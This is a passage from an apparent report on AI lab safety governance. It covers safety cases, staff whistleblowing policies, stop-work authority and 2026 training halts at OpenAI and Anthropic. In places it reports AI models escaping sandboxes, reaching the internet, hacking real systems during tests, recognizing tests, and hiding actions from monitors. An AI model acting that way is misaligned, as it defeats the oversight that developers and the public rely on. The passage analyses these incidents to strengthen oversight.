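Other hazardous industries combine evidence of this sort in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible. A bakery's safety case might claim that nobody can cut a hand while clearing the slicer. The bakery could argue that lifting the guard cuts the power, and attach the results of a weekly test of the switch, so that an inspector who doubted the claim would know what to check. A record of three years without an injury would be much weaker support.

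Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should still be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also says a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

A long safety case can still be a poor one. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

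Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became paperwork to support that conclusion. When BAE Systems handed over its part, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but it gave its customer the impression that the job was done. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short, and have the people who operate the equipment write them.

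### OpenAI's plan for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

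The documentation would have to cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognize tests, and set a level of recognition above which they would not proceed. It notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. A good safety case for a training run would therefore not show that the finished model is safe for staff or customers to use.

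Several of the proposals would address what went wrong with the Nimrod. According to 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would look for weaknesses in the case and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Auditors would get enough access to check the evidence. If someone discovered a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company would immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

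Mowshowitz thought the full list would put labs far ahead of where they were but would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was that this approach works by listing dangers, so it doesn't help with those nobody has listed. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because otherwise a lab could report no incidents while its last layer of protection stopped repeated attempts.

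By November OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether protections are sufficient, which leaves open how often the group must. The company also signed agreements with four outside organizations that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

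- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are worth examining because evidence could prove them wrong. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. The claim about detectable reasoning looks the weakest, given what OpenAI reported about Astra.

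Some people who knew this work best have left. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter from three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October. In it, Jasmine Wang describes herself as a former co-lead of the safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak says he had worked on finding the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability. An argument of this kind is harder to question when its authors have gone, though their colleagues may be able to carry on without them.

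### How to read Anthropic's risk ratings

Labs publish many of their assurances in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern goes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure before it reaches a system card. The resulting rating can be only a few words long.

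In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It rated the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but disputed parts of the argument. One concern was that the model might have recognized some of the tests.

The outside review makes this a stronger assurance than most. Its weakness is that one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. NASA's engineers and managers discovered how much their estimates differed only because they had used numbers. The difference affects decisions, since a pause that is justified at a risk of 1 in 1,000 may not be at 1 in a million.

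Other ratings are about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Opus 4.6 system card concluded, partly from a survey, that the model could not yet do the work of a junior researcher. None of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed thought it could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 16 unanimous answers from a random sample would still be consistent with about 17% of staff disagreeing. The answers were also opinions, and Anthropic's employees have an interest in the result. Measuring the pace of research, as METR later did at the company, is a better way to test such a conclusion.

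Public statements can be more confident than the ratings. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. That is a much stronger claim than "very low but not negligible", and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic's models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic may have meant only that its current guardrails were good enough, but then it would need to say which models and uses it meant.

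### Questions for whoever signed the assurance

An employee can test an assurance without redoing the analysis, by asking the person responsible for it:

- Which version of the model does this cover, with which tools, and with which safeguards switched on?
- What counts as a failure, and did anyone change the definition after seeing results?
- How many independent trials were there, and how many failures a day could they have missed at the scale we plan?
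- In how many of the tests did the model seem to know it was in a test, and how would we know if it had kept quiet about it?
- What single fault would disable two of our safeguards at once?
- Who tried to prove this wrong, what were they not allowed to see, and where is the reply to their objections?
- Which hazards are still open, and who agreed to accept them?
- What result would make you withdraw this assurance, and would we find out before the next run starts?

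## How staff can raise a concern inside a lab

An employee who asks about an assurance and gets poor answers has to decide whom to tell next. Raising a concern means telling someone inside the organization about a suspected danger or wrongdoing. Most concerns should end with a colleague or manager fixing the problem. Formal procedures are for cases where the manager disagrees, does not reply or caused the problem.

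### From a first doubt to a written answer

Suppose an engineer finds that the monitors were off during last night's cybersecurity tests. She should first ask the team that runs the tests, who can switch the monitors on quickly and may know something she doesn't. If they say the schedule leaves no time, she needs to reach someone who can change it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did reach people with that authority, but an email comes with no deadline for a reply, no investigator and no appeal.

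A staff member with a concern should write down what they saw, when they saw it and what they think could happen, and keep their observations separate from their guesses. If the note is dated, people can later judge whether the concern made sense at the time.

When someone raises a concern about a lab's tests, the person who investigates it should not be responsible for those tests. If a bakery assistant complains that people clear the slicer with a wooden spoon, the manager who taught them to do it should not investigate the complaint. At a lab, the investigator also has to understand the technical problem, and the few people who do may be close colleagues of the team under review.

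An engineer who raises a concern needs a written answer with reasons, so she can tell whether the person who made the decision understood her. The answer should say which facts both sides agree on, what they still dispute, who accepted the risk and what new evidence would reopen the question. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision. Aviation, nuclear regulation and spaceflight each have a procedure that does part of this well.

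### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The FAA pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too.

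Each report has a strip with the sender's name and telephone number. NASA's analysts can call the sender to ask what happened, then return the strip without keeping a copy. They remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database, and they alert the FAA or others if a danger looks urgent. The system is confidential but not anonymous, which is an advantage because analysts can question a witness whom NASA will later be unable to name.

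Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. Neither the immunity nor the confidentiality covers crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

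The weakness is that NASA can't make anyone act on a report. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there for years. That March the National Transportation Safety Board announced that flight records since October 2021 contained 15,214 cases in which a helicopter and an airliner came within about a nautical mile of each other while less than 400 feet apart vertically.

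An AI version would need an outside recipient that every lab trusted with its secrets. A single lab could copy the limited immunity much more easily. An engineer who accidentally switches off a monitor is often the first to know, but has reason to keep quiet if reporting the mistake could lead to punishment.

### A panel at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for employees who think the agency itself has made a technical, legal or policy mistake. They first discuss the disagreement informally. If that fails, they can file a "differing professional opinion", a written statement of the agency's position, why they think it is wrong and what could happen as a result.

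A senior manager then appoints a panel of three people who were not involved in the original decision, one of them chosen from names the dissenter suggested. The panel reviews the technical question and reports to the manager, who issues a written decision with reasons. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's top staff official and can ask the NRC to publish the file. The procedure does not keep the dissenter anonymous, which would be hard anyway because the panel needs to question them.

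In July 2013 Michael Peck, who had inspected the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used the agency's differing professional opinion process to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed. He wanted the plant shut until its owner had shown that the equipment would survive. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September.

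The NRC panel may have been right about the earthquakes, but the case took 14 months, and the plant ran throughout. If the time horizon of a lab's best model doubled every four months, it would grow about 11-fold during a case that long. A lab that copies the panel has to finish each case in days or pause the disputed work until the panel has finished.

Some staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have also gone around its internal procedures. In 2016, seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens to make plants correct an electrical fault that could disable emergency equipment. The fault was discovered at an Illinois plant in 2012.

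### Formal dissent after Columbia

After the loss of Columbia, NASA wrote rules for situations like the one in which Rodney Rocha drafted his email but did not send it. An employee who hears a decision can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint memo stating which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, so managers higher up read the objection in terms its author has accepted.

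At NASA, a dissent goes to the next level of management and to the technical authorities, a separate line of engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding does not come from the project. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal all the way to the administrator. NASA keeps the decision and the reasons for it on record.

An early test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that they opposed launching because foam could still break off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them, knowing the risk he was accepting. They did not take their objection further because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, but, as with the O-rings, that is weak evidence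 that Griffin was right.

A formal process for raising doubts doesn't help if staff think using it is too much work. On 16 July 2013, astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet began to fill with water during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. Water had appeared in the helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag. NASA's investigators found that flight controllers were reluctant to start a formal investigation of the first leak because they thought it would be too much work.

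### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns and contractors. It makes much firmer promises to people who report misconduct than to those who raise AI safety concerns.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include unsafe behaviour by a model, weak monitoring and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. It defines misconduct as breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. A breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if intentional.

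OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) says it introduced the line in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days.

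OpenAI prefers that staff raise AI safety concerns through ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The policy sets no deadline and offers no appeal, but Compliance will tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

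Safety concerns arguably should be treated differently, because well-informed people disagree about how much monitoring is enough, and a compliance officer is not the right person to settle it. But a review that checks only whether the right people made a decision can miss that the decision was bad. The engineer who found the monitors off has a safety concern unless someone intentionally broke a policy. If executives knew the monitors were off and chose to continue, Compliance could close her case as a business decision made by the proper people. The NRC's panel would have to say whether the decision was sound.

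OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action against someone for using the policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion and repeatedly isolating someone. It says retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, or anyone who filed a report would be permanently exempt from criticism. But a manager who wants to punish someone would probably do it through a poor performance review, so the exclusion covers the cases that are hardest to judge. OpenAI says it may check on people 30 to 45 days after certain investigations close, which could easily be before their next review. For a year after someone raises a concern, a lab could have a person outside their management chain examine any fall in their ratings.

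The policy also lets staff report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. But it lists taking documents outside the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it. An engineer who documents a danger and keeps her notes at home for safekeeping could therefore be committing misconduct.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, notes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the reporting policy leaves other misconduct to policies Anthropic had not published.

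Anthropic's staff can report concerns anonymously through NAVEX, an outside supplier of reporting systems. In the version of this process that AIWI reviewed, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The officer understands the rules better than almost anyone, but also helps to run the system that the employee believes has failed. Someone with a complaint about both the officer and the president would need a route to the board.

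Anthropic has since revised the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology, assessed a version from March 2026 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies. The policy received full marks for listing prohibited forms of retaliation, for anonymous two-way communication and for protecting people who report that the company has misled regulators or evaluators. It scored zero on providing a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, on deadlines and on appeals.

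Anthropic's policy protects safety concerns more strongly than OpenAI's in one respect, because it treats a suspected breach of the company's safety rules as grounds for an investigation whether or not the breach was intentional. But its scope is narrower, since it doesn't cover an engineer's concern that the rules themselves are too weak.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three has published a full whistleblowing policy. Google's public code of conduct, which applies to Google DeepMind, lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google said it acknowledges a concern within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reports an outcome within 90, the firmest deadlines any lab claimed. It also said staff have a right to go to regulators if it misses them. Outsiders can't check these claims against the policy.

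Meta has an internal policy for raising concerns and was still drafting one for AI risks when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Under the draft, staff could report anonymously, and every report would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer has the power to fix a reported problem but may also have caused it.

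xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy covered violations of the law, but it did not select violations of its safety framework or credible safety concerns that break no rule. It set no deadlines. It also answered that the policy named none of the survey's examples of retaliation, which included dismissal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
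| Public policy | Yes | For breaches of its scaling policy | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct only | No |
| Safety concerns covered | Any risk of harm from its AI | Suspected breaches of its scaling policy | Broad, by its own account | Breaches of its framework and catastrophic dangers (draft) | Violations of the law |
| Who receives them | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several recipients, including the board | Governance team and two senior officials (draft) | Managers, legal department, HR |
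| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (draft) | Yes, but no specified technical protection |
| Deadline for a safety concern | None | None found | 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | None found | None |
| Appeal | None | None found | Partial | None found | None found |

### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which it groups into five categories.

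| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although according to OpenAI's policy the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for deadlines that the company promises only for reports of misconduct, and removing those marks would lower its overall score by 0.8.

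Meta's rise is also hard to interpret. The institute gives a zero where it has no information. Meta is not among the companies whose 2025 survey answers the institute published, but it did answer in 2026, so some of the improvement probably reflects better disclosure rather than better protection. The institute's experts added that Meta's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its reasonable scores.

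The low scores are more informative because they are consistent across companies. In July, no company earned any points for measuring whether its system works, having it audited by outsiders, or monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Only Google earned any points for appeals.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations on the previous version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. It still wanted a way to appeal, clearer independence for Compliance and a statement of which promises an employee could enforce in court. Most American technology workers have at-will contracts, under which a company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, so a promise in a policy may add little to what the law already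 guarantees.

Staff may not know the policies well enough to notice these gaps. *AI Companies*, the web page for AIWI's campaign for published policies, reports from interviews that a large share of insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One person in AIWI's anonymous survey expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and the people who answered may have been unusually worried. It is running a larger survey of frontier lab staff, with an ethics review by Coventry University, and plans to publish a report on the results.

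### When the company's lawyers receive the report

Company lawyers work for the company. If an engineer tells one that the monitors were off, the lawyer may have to advise on how to fix the problem, whether to tell a regulator and how to defend the company if the engineer later sues. Her account could help the company's defence. The company may also be able to keep the lawyer's notes out of court under attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects confidential legal advice.

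*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, criticized OpenAI for running its reporting channels through the legal team. The 2026 policy improves on this by giving Compliance the central role. But Legal is still one of the places to report misconduct, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of Legal.

When a company wants to avoid a disaster, it has the same interest as an engineer who raises a concern, and its lawyers know which dangers it must report. Their interests conflict when fixing the problem would cost the company more than it expects to lose, when executives are at fault, or when the engineer has already suffered for speaking up. In those cases, the report should go to someone who answers to the board or works outside the company, and who has no part in defending the company against the engineer. The engineer should also talk to their own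 lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

Figures on retaliation exaggerate the danger of reporting internally before going outside the company. AIWI cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial regulator, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers and the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases had first reported internally. The two figures describe different groups, and a company can't easily punish someone who went to the regulator in secret. The engineer still risks retaliation by reporting internally, but only someone inside the lab can turn the monitors on right away.

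### Teams that report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, expected better hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. She compared surveys of eight nursing units at two hospitals with six months of error data. The rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the units with better leadership and teamwork had higher rates.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she argued that the figures counted only the errors people had detected, and that nurses in the better units were more willing to talk about them. An observer who did not know the error rates visited the units and described how open each one was. The most open units tended to have the most recorded errors. Eight units is a very small sample, and the study can't show how many errors each unit really made. But it does show that a manager could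 make a serious mistake by rewarding the unit with the lowest count.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

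The best evidence on formal channels comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer later lawsuits and government fines. In a 2018 summary of the work in *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

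Well-managed companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so the reports may not have caused the difference. Most complaints in such systems are also about ordinary matters, such as harassment and fraud. The study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but it offers very little evidence about whether a hotline would help a lab catch a dangerous model.

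### Why few reports can be a bad sign

A low number of reports can mean that there is little danger or that much of it goes unreported, as with the monitor's flags for Astra. Suppose staff at one lab notice 50 dangers in a year and report 10% of them, while staff at another notice 20 and report 80%. The first lab's executives see 5 reports and the second's see 16, even though staff at the first lab noticed more dangers.

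A lab can estimate how many incidents staff don't report by checking their reports against incidents found in other ways. Suppose monitors and audits find 40 incidents in a year, 10 of which staff had separately reported. That suggests staff report about a quarter of incidents. If they reported 30 in total, the real number is probably around 30 ÷ ¼, or 120. This estimate would be too low if staff and monitors tend to notice the same obvious incidents, but it is still more informative than the number of reports alone.

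AIWI wants companies to publish whistleblowing figures, including how many people who raised concerns say they suffered retaliation and how many have since left. A 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. According to AIWI, Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting system and has informally given METR some information about how staff use it. If a lab did publish its figures and they fell suddenly after a well-known critic left, the fall would deserve investigation.

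## Who can slow or stop the work

Even if an engineer's concern gets a prompt, careful answer, the run may continue because the person who answered has no power to stop it. Hazardous industries give people that power by letting any worker stop a job, giving engineers outside the project a veto, or forbidding the work until someone has certified it. In a bakery, for example, an assistant could unplug the slicer without asking, an electrician could refuse to let the manager bypass the guard, or the slicer could stay off until an inspector approved it.

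Stop-work authority is the fastest of these, but it depends on workers recognizing the danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop the job. The crew misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed, so they saw no reason to stop. Since 2013, American regulations have required offshore operators to give every worker this right. A senior person on the installation decides when work resumes, which makes it easier for a junior worker to call a halt, because they don't have to judge whether the danger was real.

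The engineers' veto belongs to a technical authority, like those that hear formal dissents at NASA. After the loss of Columbia, the accident board wanted NASA to create one with sole power to waive requirements, because shuttle managers had been waiving their own. The engineers need their own budget and sources of information, or they will judge only what project managers choose to show them.

If work needs a safety certificate, the project has to show that the work is safe, and it can't go ahead while that is in doubt. On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers instead had to show that flying was dangerous. However, people may come to treat the certificate as paperwork, as they did with the Nimrod's safety case.

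### SUBSAFE

The US Navy combines a technical authority with a certificate in its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, causing the reactor to lose power. The crew then could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air lines. Some later analysts have argued that an electrical failure came first.

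The shipyard had recently tested 145 of Thresher's brazed joints and found about 14% below standard. Thresher had roughly 3,000 such joints, so around 400 may have been defective, but the submarine went to sea.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE that December. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and the systems that let a flooding submarine surface. For each part, the shipyard must have what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a test record that someone else can check. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, even if it looks perfect.

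Three groups share control. The programme manager manages the budget and schedule, the technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office audits the work. The manager can choose the cheapest option the technical authority accepts but cannot choose one it has rejected. Later changes void a certificate, so if a worker opens a certified joint to reach something behind it, the yard has to document the work and test the joint again.

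The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which it had never certified. It had put off some of the safety work and let the submarine sail with a depth limit. Nobody has established why the Scorpion sank.

The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were more dangerous for many reasons. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost one submarine to a battery explosion and one to a collision, which are not the main hazards SUBSAFE addresses. Thresher was the only loss of the relevant kind in about 18 years. At that rate, one would expect about 3.5 more in the next 63 years, and the chance of none would be *e*^(−3.5), or about 3%. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but a rate based on one accident could be far off, and the Navy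 also improved its designs and training.

The evidence behind the certificates was also sometimes unsound. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017, and the Navy kept certifying submarines that contained it. None of them sank, perhaps because the designers had left a wide safety margin. The record also doesn't cover other dangers, such as fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami, and the Navy scrapped it.

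An AI lab can copy the division of powers and the rule about changes, but the evidence is harder to copy. Engineers know how strong a joint has to be, while nobody has an equivalent figure for how aligned a model has to be.

### Who decides at three labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's thresholds allowed it.

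The advisory group resembles a technical authority but has less power than the Navy's engineers, because its members are OpenAI leaders and the people it advises can overrule it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the rules may also change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also requires OpenAI to record why it accepts a risk and what could make that reasoning fail. This is similar to the Navy's rule about reopened joints, although OpenAI commits to routinely checking whether its model reports need updating only once every six months. The document gives individual employees no right to stop work. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its 30-minute rule for top-level alerts,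 but an engineer's own doubt does not trigger that rule.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy. They keep the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors, informed. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough.

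| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the risks | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | Board and its safety committee | Board | Not specified |
| What the board sees | Decisions under the framework and major changes to the rules | Risk reports and changes to the policy | Not specified |
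| Any employee's right to stop work | None stated | None stated | None stated |

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. It would no longer stop on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and separately listed the precautions it thought the whole industry should take.

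Its main reason was that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

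Transformer called the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Vaughan described this kind of drift at NASA. The change also does badly on Barkett and colleagues' test for slipping standards, because the main reason for the change was competition.

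In Anthropic's defence, a pledge it did not intend to keep would have given false reassurance, and withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it quietly. But the old policy gave an employee a definite commitment to cite. Under the new one, she would have to persuade executives both that the risk was too high and that the company was far enough ahead to accept a delay.

### What stopped in 2026, and what restarted it

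| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
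| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Attempts by AI agents to break the defences | Repairs to the flaws they found |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal alignment tests | The October release | Availability of GPT-6 Astra | None announced |
| Anthropic, summer | Came after its models had breached three organizations during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Other training | Anthropic's own judgment |
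| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next model, until at least January | Work with existing models | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |

As far as either company has disclosed, its own leaders decided on every halt. No regulator or outside evaluator ordered one.

After the breach, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. This was much more careful than its response in early July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests after repairing one service. By 18 August many jobs were still waiting for new security controls, and safety research had priority.

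OpenAI's 11-day pause in frontier model training in September uncovered security flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that its test agents could "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

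The public had to rely on OpenAI's own account for much of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

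OpenAI resumed training after a pause but did not announce this for 22 days. Six days after the announcement, when the pause had been over for four weeks, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to keep it in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns before the model reached customers. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". She said the company kept a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But shelving a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model internally, and OpenAI's escapes happened during internal work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping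 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide.

Anthropic announced its summer halt in a post on 31 August. Earlier that month it had argued that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

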